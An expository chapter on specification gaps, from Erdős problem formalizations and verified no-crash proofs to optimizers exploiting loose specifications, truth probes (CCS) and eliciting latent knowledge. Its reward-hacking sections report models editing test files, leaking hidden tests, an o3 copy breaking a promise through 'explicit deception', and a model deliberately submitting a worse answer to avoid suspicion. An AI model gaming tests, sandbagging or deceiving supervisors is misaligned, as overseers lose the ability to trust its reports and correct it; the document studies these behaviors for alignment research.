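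The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power. In the version Aristotle proved, it does, because 3⁰ = 4⁰ = 7⁰ = 1. That version follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. If an increasing list of numbers starts with 1, and each number is at most one more than the sum of all those before it, then every whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. The powers meet this condition. If m is the next power in the list, then for each d the powers already listed are 1, d, d² and so on, stopping just before some power dᵉ that is at least m. They add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (m − 1)/(d − 1). Added over all the d's, this comes to at least m − 1, as the criterion requires. The harder version excludes 1, so the criterion doesn't apply.

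In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion of the result that Nguyễn (2025) opened among Lean users, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained that the harder version comes from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three colleagues, and the easier one from two collections of problems that Erdős published alone in 1997. Bloom thought it possible that Erdős had miswritten his own question. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, likewise attributes the easy solution to a hypothesis that Erdős omitted. Boris Alexeev of Harmonic had called the Lean statement a faithful formalization of a slightly stronger form of what the website asked, and he was right, since the condition had gone missing from the English version decades before anyone translated the problem into Lean.

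In other cases, a single word is ambiguous. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom review an agent that attempted all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems in a public library. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, but settled only four of the problems unambiguously. Problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. The agent disproved the claim in the first part of the problem under the definition that requires this share to approach an exact value. It proved the claim for upper density, the highest level that the share keeps coming back to. The question is still open for lower density.

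The agent proved only a variant of problem 138, and a different prover, described in *h1* (2026), also proved a variant. Let W(k) be the smallest N such that, however we colour the numbers 1 to N with two colours, some k evenly spaced numbers share a colour. *h1* contains a proof that W(k)/2ᵏ grows without limit. The main question is whether the kth root of W(k) also grows without limit, which is a much stronger claim. For example, if W(k) were k × 2ᵏ, W(k)/2ᵏ would be k and grow without limit, but the kth root of W(k) would approach 2. The same prover solved two conjectures from another list after their formal statements were corrected.

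These proofs are real mathematics, and the papers state which version of the problem each proof settles. A headline that gives only the problem's number omits the version.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property more exactly. The proofs cover 239 entry points, where a test program feeds arbitrary input to a library. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. They do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs.

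So the proofs don't cover a function that none of these test programs calls, a 70-megabyte file, or a phone with a different kind of processor. They also don't guarantee correct results. If the library unpacked every file incorrectly, a test program would still exit normally unless it contained an assertion comparing the unpacked contents with the original.

The property is still very useful, since attackers exploit memory errors. Engineers can also define it once and examine the definition carefully, because "doesn't crash" means much the same for every library. A more ambitious property, such as "unpacks files correctly", needs a new definition for each file format.

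### Checking a specification

People can at least read a specification, which is usually far shorter than the proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude's proof of the theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, but the theorem itself fits on one line. A reader has to understand that line and the definitions behind it, and the computer can check the rest. For their set of Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom use the program Comparator to confirm that a submitted proof is of exactly the statement they approved, with the same definitions. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that for another Erdős problem, number 367, Alexeev had Aristotle write the Lean proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits".

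A surprisingly short proof is also a good reason to reread the statement, though it doesn't show that the statement is wrong. In the discussion of problem 124, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that Aristotle's solution was very short and that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. Another participant objected that nobody can rule out a three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

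A *vacuity check* tests whether anything can meet the condition in an if-then statement. It would catch Kimina's theorem, because no natural number meets its condition, but it would miss the faulty condition in *VERINA*, which most valid inputs meet. Vempaty and colleagues use a cruder check, which tests whether the requirement on the output mentions any separately defined condition. It takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it rejects a sound requirement that an engineer has written out in full, and it accepts MaxCorrect.

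Test cases are better at exposing the fault in MaxCorrect. Engineers supply outputs that the specification should accept and others that it should reject. MaxCorrect should reject 0 as an output for the list [5, 3, 7], but it accepts it. Test cases also exposed the faulty condition in *VERINA*. But somebody has to think of the right case. In another of Vempaty and colleagues' experiments, every program had passed both the verifier and their crude check, yet between 11 and 15 per cent failed tests that the system hadn't been given.

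Fonseca and colleagues damaged the program instead of the output. If a broken program still passes verification, the specification may be missing something. Their tool made random changes to three of IronFleet's functions until it had disabled the handling of repeated requests without causing verification to fail. This took 18 attempts on average for one function and 8,015 for another. The method can find a missing requirement only if the program happens to meet it, since otherwise there is no correct behavior to break.

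Engineers can also try to prove consequences that they expect. Fonseca and colleagues proved from the specifications of IronFleet and a simple counter that a single request could leave the counter at any value, which a counter shouldn't allow. An engineer could try to prove that a sorting specification permits exactly one output for every input. The attempt would fail for each of the incomplete specifications in the table above. This test wouldn't suit the hospital robot, which should have many permitted routes through the ward. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who didn't write the specification write such tests, and concede that the top-level specification still has no higher specification to be checked against.

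A similar check is independent second formalization, in which two people separately translate the same English into Lean and then try to prove their versions equivalent. If one had made x a natural number and the other a real number, the proof would fail and they would find out why. Using a language model as the second reader takes less human effort but is less reliable. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. A second translation can reveal the first translator's mistakes but not errors in the English itself. Two people who had each carefully formalized problem 124 from Erdős's 1997 collections would have agreed with each other, and both would have left out the condition that made it hard. Somebody had to go back to the 1996 paper to find that condition.

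## What does an optimizer add to a loose specification?

Aristotle solved the easy version of problem 124 by searching for a proof of the statement it was given. A system that searches for actions can exploit a missing condition in the same way, and it may hurt somebody. Putnam's argument only needs unintended models to exist. He could argue that "cat" could stand for cherries without producing a permutation, and producing one would have harmed nobody. But an *optimizer* compares many ways of meeting a requirement and keeps the one that scores best. If its designers never foresaw that one, a robot may still do it.

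### Searching with the meanings fixed

Suppose the ward's specification requires that the tablets reach every bed and that the robot not hit a patient. Every word has its intended meaning, so "hit" covers only what the robot itself strikes. Let S be the set of plans that satisfy the specification. Some plans in S are *gap plans*, which the engineers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. For example, the robot could save time by shoving carts out of its way, and one could roll into Ana.

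Here, a planner returns the member of S that completes the delivery round in the fewest minutes. It therefore returns a gap plan exactly when the quickest gap plan is quicker than the quickest intended plan.

The planner searches over outcomes, not over interpretations. It doesn't give "hit" a new meaning, and when the cart rolls into Ana, the specification is still true as its writers understood it. The planner doesn't need the concept of a loophole either, since it only compares numbers of minutes. Complete permutations give it no new plans, because they leave S unchanged. Gaps in the specification come from missing conditions and from predicates that nobody has settled beyond the recorded cases. If a classifier wrongly labels some shoves harmless and the planner relies on its labels, plans with those shoves are in S too.

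### A hundred gap plans among 10,100

Suppose S contains 10,000 intended plans and 100 gap plans. A robot that picks one plan at random picks a gap plan about 1 per cent of the time. If it instead considers 100 different plans drawn at random, at least one is a gap plan about 63 per cent of the time. Whether it then picks a gap plan depends on how it chooses among the 100.

Suppose intended plans take 10 to 100 minutes and gap plans take 1 to 50, with each plan's duration drawn independently and uniformly from its range. If the robot chooses the quickest of 10 random plans, it chooses a gap plan about 4 per cent of the time. This rises to 18 per cent with 100 plans and 84 per cent with 1,000. If the robot compares all 10,100, an intended plan can be the quickest only if every gap plan takes more than 10 minutes. The probability of that is 40/49 for a single gap plan and (40/49)¹⁰⁰ for all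 of them, which is less than two in a billion.

The result depends on gap plans being quicker than intended ones. If gap plans took 150 to 200 minutes, any intended plan would be quicker than any gap plan, so searching for the quickest plan would make the robot safer than picking at random. With two plans to compare, it would choose a gap plan only if both were gap plans, which would happen about once in 10,000 tries.

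Gap plans don't have to be quicker on average for the planner to choose one. Suppose they take anywhere from 5 to 1,000 minutes, about nine times as long on average as the intended plans. The probability that at least one of the 100 takes less than 10 minutes is still about 40 per cent. Leaving out a condition does often make plans quicker, because respecting a condition usually takes some effort. For example, waiting for a nurse to move a cart takes longer than shoving it.

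The example also illustrates *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If plans are picked at random, one that satisfies the specification has a 99 per cent chance of being one the engineers would accept. But when a plan is picked for speed from the whole set, satisfying the specification is no evidence that the engineers would accept it, although neither the specification nor the plans have changed. Something similar happens when the measure is a learned score. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) cites a finding that optimising a learned reward too far can lower scores under a separate reference reward.

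### Reward hacking in trained models

Researchers were collecting cases like this long before language models could write software. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. In 2020 DeepMind discussed a list of similar cases, most of which involved small programs in games and simulations.

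General-purpose models that people use for work now do this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely trying to score well by writing the expected answers to test cases into their code, training on the test set and playing down problems.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, an automated *grader* scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For programming tasks the grader usually runs a set of tests, so the specification is in effect "the tests pass". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research trained this way without checking how they reached their solutions. Both learned to edit the files containing the tests, which made the tests pass in the ordinary sense of the word.

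That was a deliberate experiment, but similar behavior appears in commercial models. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

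### Following the grader

A model that edits test files may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call this tendency *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that pursues the developers' goals.

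To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a programming task that it could complete only with that tool.

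The models came from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. A copy from early in the run broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The late copy's rate was already close to 87 per cent before it read any of the documents, so the large change was the drop to 9 per cent after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

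A second experiment used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as the run went on, whether it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less when the documents instead described a conflict between two of those other sources. The two models that had learned to edit test files also followed the grader more than the original models did. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

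The trend over training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the invented documents didn't work well. Even so, the two studies are a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

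### Why some tricks spread

A planner that compares every plan will find a quick plan that exploits a gap in the specification, however rare such plans are. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows sometimes. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers the same prompt several times, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation in which traits that go with high reward become more common, but a trait absent from all possible outputs never appears.

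*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate equation for this. Let p be the share of outputs that show some behavior, and let L be its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Let g be the behavior's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations, and k a constant that depends on the training method. Then

*dL/dt ≈ 2kg·p(1 − p)*

The behavior becomes rarer if g is negative, as with gap plans that take longer, and more common if g is positive, though slowly at first. The product p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when 1 per cent of outputs show the behavior and 0.25 when half do, so L rises about 25 times as fast in the second case. Engineers who look for an unwanted behavior early in training may therefore find very little of it, then see it become common quite suddenly.

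The advantage g is an average, which can hide rare disasters. *TAP* (2026) studies agents that can either act on a request at once or first check whether it is safe. Acting at once is harmless and saves steps in about 90 per cent of episodes, but it causes harm in the rest, which checking almost always prevents. Acting at once still had the higher average reward on all three benchmarks, so the agents, which rarely checked at the start, checked even less as GRPO training went on and became less safe.

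Training may also favor reward-seeking because it works on nearly every task, while editing test files works only where a model can edit them. Suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own trick that appears in 1 per cent of the outputs for that task. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards appears in only 0.1 per cent of outputs, but on every kind of task. If all these behaviors have the same advantage and the general habit carries over from one task to the next, a pass through all the tasks reinforces the habit 100 times as much as any single trick.

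These numbers are invented, but the blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. In that model, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start. If real training works this way, adding more varied examples, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson from narrow ones, could also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one quantitatively.

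### Knowing what was meant

A capable planner could know what the engineers meant and still choose the gap plan, because its choice depends only on S and on the durations. A modern language model that reads the ward's specification can surely work out that nobody wants a cart to roll into Ana. But if we add "the engineers would hate this" to the planner's description of the world, the gap plan is still in S and still takes less time.

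Trained models are harder to judge, because nobody writes down what they aim at. Højmark and colleagues quote the reasoning of a late o3 copy that recalled the leadership's view of broken promises, worked out that the grader would run the tests, described its own plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. In another case, a user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model decided to give an even number. These examples show that a model can understand a request and deliberately do something else. Højmark and colleagues picked them because they were striking, so they don't show how often this happens.

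A model that understands people better can make the problem harder to notice. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Developers can try to train a model's aims directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, to find out whether the good behavior carries over to situations outside the training. But good scores on new benchmarks would be only weak evidence of what a model aims at, because a model that seeks reward can also do well on an honesty benchmark if it recognises the test.

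### Settling for a good enough plan

If searching hard causes the trouble, engineers can make the robot search less hard. One method, called *quantilization*, is to pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of the plans instead of taking the very best. With the original durations, the results are roughly:

| The robot picks at random from | Chance of a gap plan | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
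| all the plans | 1% | 55 minutes |
| the quickest half | 2% | 32 minutes |
| the quickest tenth | 4% | 14 minutes |
| the quickest hundredth | 20% | 9 minutes |
| only the quickest plan | almost 100% | 1.5 minutes |

Picking from the quickest tenth seems worthwhile, since it loses only about four minutes compared with the quickest intended plan. Whatever the durations, it also makes any plan at most ten times as likely as picking from the whole set would, so the chance of a gap plan can't exceed 10 per cent.

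But the guarantee depends on the set the robot starts from, and it would be useless if half of all plans were gap plans. Small risks also add up, so a robot that chooses afresh from the quickest tenth every day has about a two-in-three chance of following at least one gap plan within a month.

Another approach is to add a penalty for plans unlike anything the staff have done before. In the example, the quickest gap plan saves less than ten minutes, so adding ten minutes to every gap plan would be enough. But the penalty would also discourage a sensible detour around a flooded corridor if nobody had taken that detour before. It also has to cover every gap plan. If it misses one, perhaps because nurses often nudge carts aside themselves, there is an 18 per cent chance that this plan takes less than ten minutes, which is quicker than every intended plan.

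Engineers can also improve the score without weakening the search. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for correctly identifying a behavior they had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. A third reward, based on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model, was harder to exploit. With it, the small auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Rosu and Wang still had to include some models with nothing wrong with them in the training, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

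## Can consistency conditions pick out truth inside a trained model?

The o3 copy that described its plan as "explicit deception" told a supervisor something that its own reasoning contradicted. To forbid this, a developer might write:

*for all s, if Asserts(s) then TakesTrue(s)*

"Asserts" can stand for what the system outputs, but "TakesTrue" has to stand for something inside the system, and nobody knows in advance what that is. People can label many statements as true or false, but not what a system believes, and if the system knows more than they do, they often can't label the truth either. Some researchers have therefore tried to describe truth by its formal properties and search a trained model for whatever has them.

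### Contrast-consistent search

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the text is true. Researchers usually fit probes to labelled examples. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to fit a probe without labels. They reasoned that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features of a model are likely to satisfy.

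Their method is *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS. For each question q, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text x⁺ that answers "Yes" and another text x⁻ that answers "No". From the activations of each text they subtract the average for all texts with the same answer, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe is p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), where φ(x) is the adjusted list of activations, θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. CCS chooses θ and b to minimise the average, over all questions, of

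*L(q) = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²*

The first square is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second square penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give 0.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe fitted to labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but didn't reduce the accuracy of CCS on the same model.

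The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", because a probe that gets every answer backwards also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, though they also describe how conjunctions could show which end is true. If we reverse the truth value of every statement, "A and B" behaves like "A or B", so requiring "and" to behave like "and" would rule out the reversed probe.

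### Arbitrary features with zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes much further than reversal. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and define a probe by

*p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)*

The first square in the loss is then [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is h(q). For example, h could be 1 when the question begins with "Are":

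| Question | p(x⁺) for a probe that tracks truth | p(x⁺) for a probe that tracks "begins with 'Are'" | Loss for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four questions allow 2⁴ = 16 such functions, and a thousand questions allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for imperfect probes. Given any probe and any function g from questions to 0 or 1, we can build a new probe by replacing both of the old probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever its answer differs from g. If the two probabilities added up to 1.1, they now add up to 0.9, which is equally far from one. The new probe gives the answers in g and has the same loss as the old one, provided the loss is corrected for a slight bias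 toward low probabilities. Under the original loss, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.02.

These theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can express all of them or that training would find them. Truth could still have been the only consistent feature a linear probe could easily learn, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this by experiment.

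They ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" in place of "Yes" and "No". They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better at telling whether a review was positive than chance (50 per cent). They ran it from 50 random starting points, and many of the resulting probes identified the added word with 100 per cent accuracy.

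Real data doesn't have the word "banana" added at random, but it may well contain opinions. When the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt had Alice repeat her opinion emphatically. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always misclassifying those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, while doing well on other topics.

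In these experiments CCS seems to have found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most without using consistency, made similar predictions. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that it was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

### The comparison with Putnam

Both arguments start from a formal condition on assignments and construct unwanted assignments that meet it. The CCS condition is in effect Tarski's clause for negation. Adding his clauses for "and" and "if … then" wouldn't help much, because we can give logically independent statements any truth values we like and then work out the values of compound statements. For example, in the ward, the four statements that the robot hit Ana, that it hit Ben, that it hit c1 and that it hit c2 have 16 consistent assignments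 of truth values, only one of which describes what happened.

Putnam's permutations leave us with that one assignment, because they change only what the words stand for. Probes that meet the CCS condition, however, differ on which statements are true. In the table above, they differ on the statements about spiders and the number 7, and a monitor that used the wrong probe would pass falsehoods as true. A closer parallel in Putnam's work is "V = L", which is true in some models of set theory and false in others.

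This difference makes the CCS problem more dangerous than a permutation but easier to address. A complete permutation gives every sentence the right truth value, so no labelled example can count against it. But a few labelled reviews would expose the banana probe, and a probe fitted to labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

Adding more consistency conditions resembles the "just more theory" exchange. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to rule out features like bananas but not features like Alice's opinion, because a model that can simulate people will have features for what those people believe, and a person's beliefs are roughly consistent too. Collin Burns, one of the inventors of CCS, had suggested that there would be only a few such features, so researchers could check each one to find the model's own beliefs. Neither he nor Farquhar and colleagues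 have counted them, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, since a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

The experiment with Alice's explicit opinion also contains a small indeterminacy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might track her opinion or whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one earlier in the prompt. These two features agree on every example in the experiment, but a prompt in which Alice gave her opinion in other words could separate them.

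### Eliciting latent knowledge

Developers can train a model with labels only where people know the answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what to do in other cases. Suppose a security system guards a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what a camera there will show if the system carries out a certain plan. If the plan leads to tampering with the camera, the model's internal calculations may contain the information that a thief has taken the diamond, even though the predicted video shows it in place. Developers could use cases in which people know what happened to train a second program, a *reporter*, to answer questions about the vault using the model's internal state.

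A reporter that directly translates the information in the predictor would do well in this training. So would a *human simulator*, which computes what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | "Is the diamond there?" Direct translator | "Is the diamond there?" Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | an empty pedestal | No | No |
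| A thief takes it after hacking the camera | the diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two rows, but they need the reporter for the third. Consistency doesn't help here either, because the human simulator describes a consistent world in which nobody touched the diamond.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which introduced the problem, offered prizes for solutions. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes the main families among 197 proposals and gives a counterexample to each. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers can differ when the video is the same, as the direct translator's do. A bad reporter could satisfy this by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the worlds that fit the video. Other proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI, and added consistency conditions to stop the reporter from using its answers as a code. The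 reporter could still hide a code in its answers about facts that nothing else constrains, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

A third idea is to favour continuity by penalising sudden changes in the answers. Suppose thieves put a fake picture in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" makes a tiny change to its state and a large change to the world it describes, so the method could penalise the direct translator instead. ARC deliberately looks for the worst case, and these counterexamples show how each method could fail without showing that it usually would.

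Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is the one to which the agent assigns the highest probability. A weather program that hasn't detected that its wind gauge is jammed can honestly report no wind during a gale. For agents that are capable and well-informed enough, the two coincide, so rewarding true answers looks like a way to train honesty.

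Suppose, though, that whoever evaluates the answers is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. An agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict then scores as well in training as an honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favor one high-scoring agent over another, it may produce either. Predictable mistakes by the evaluator during training are worse, because every optimal agent must then reproduce them. In the vault, this would happen if people labelled some hacked videos "safe".

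The theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome, and it doesn't rule out methods that inspect an agent's internals as well as its answers. It also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that every question unambiguously refers to one of them. These assumptions exclude Putnam's problem, but the human simulator is still possible.

### Extrapolating from easy cases

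ARC thinks the central problem is to learn a mapping that connects the way an AI represents the world with the way people do. In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Alex Flint argues that no algorithm can safely learn this mapping from a limited set of easy cases. He supposes that such an algorithm exists and meets two modest requirements. Its reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". The reporter must also answer "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

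Since every "yes" is correct, we can add the new case to the easy set and run the algorithm again. Flint assumes that we can keep finding predictors whose calculations contain what the next reporter needs. If so, the process continues until every case is answered correctly, including cases so strange that people would have to revise their concepts. He thinks such revisions depend on what we value. A diamond's owner wouldn't care if it were turned into its mirror image, but a dog whose molecules had been mirror-reversed would look healthy and starve, because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. If the labels covered only plain factual questions, it is unclear where the algorithm got the information about our values. An algorithm that stopped before reaching such cases would need the same information to determine when to stop.

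Flint says he has no formal impossibility proof, and readers of his post disputed several steps of his argument. One objected that he starts with questions that have objective answers and ends with cases where the question no longer has a clear meaning. If we exclude those cases from the start, reaching all the others is much less surprising. Another suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous", so that a planner could choose a future in which the diamond is clearly safe and never need a ruling on a diamond that had been taken apart and reassembled. A third thought there might be a large set of cases that people can't label but where their concepts still apply normally, including all the logical consequences of the labelled cases. The process could grow to fill that set and stop.

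The iteration can also grow forever without reaching everything, just as a process that adds the even numbers one by one never gets to 3. Errors can accumulate too. If each new answer has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that the first hundred are all correct is about 37 per cent.

The argument seems to depend mostly on the requirement that "yes" is never wrong. Finite labels alone can't guarantee this, just as records of a brush and a crash didn't settle the case of the shove. A reporter can safely go beyond the labels only with an additional assumption, such as that greater force is never less harmful. Flint's missing information would have to come from assumptions like this, and some of them will indeed depend on what people value. That counts against a fully automatic method with a guarantee, but not against one in which people supply the assumptions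 and check them.

### Truth and deception probes in new settings

Most recent work uses labels and tests whether a probe still works on data unlike its training set. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always scores false statements above true ones gets 0.

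In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, the probes were almost perfect on these sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They behaved as if they tracked whether the city and the country belong together. A negation condition like that of CCS would have ruled them out, so consistency is worth checking even though it isn't sufficient. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, but even there Poulis and colleagues found truth directions reliable mainly when the model recalled facts, and less so when it had to count or calculate.

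Better labels can remove some shortcuts. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) appended "True" or "False" to a model's own answers and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was right. They used both words equally often with correct and incorrect answers, so the probe could not rely on an answer's length or style. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third about obscure subjects. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. The models were small, with two to three billion parameters. The labels were based on whether an answer was correct, not on whether the model treated it as correct.

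Results for deception are just as uneven. In *Rift* (2026), a probe carried over between different ways of eliciting lies, with a mean score of 0.873 within one family of models. When honest and lying prompts had the same length, it also carried over between languages, but transfer between families of models was more fragile. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on lies told in role-play. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about concealed insider trading, but only 0.606 on *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly).

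The activations did contain the information the probe needed. Yoo and Skapars raised the scores from 0.706 to 0.929 and from 0.606 to 0.832 by restricting the probe to between 8 and 15 directions. But they chose those directions using labels from the new tests. When a language model chose them from descriptions instead, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them. The paper's probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophancy, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. The fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant seems to make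 sycophancy harder to detect. In the largest Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before fine-tuning and 0.62 after.

In the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counted as a lie because the user expected a false one. A perfect truth detector would score 0 on this test. A probe trained on this kind of data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, as we might expect if the probe had partly learned to detect falsehood. Before calling this a failure, a developer would have to decide whether "honest" means saying what is true or doing what the user expects.

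A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all these kinds of statement together did well on every one, so a general direction existed despite the poor transfer. But they needed labelled examples of sycophancy and the inverted lies to find it, and nobody would have such labels for the hacked camera in the vault. They also warn that even a probe trained this broadly may miss new kinds of deception.

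## Do trained models arrive at human concepts?

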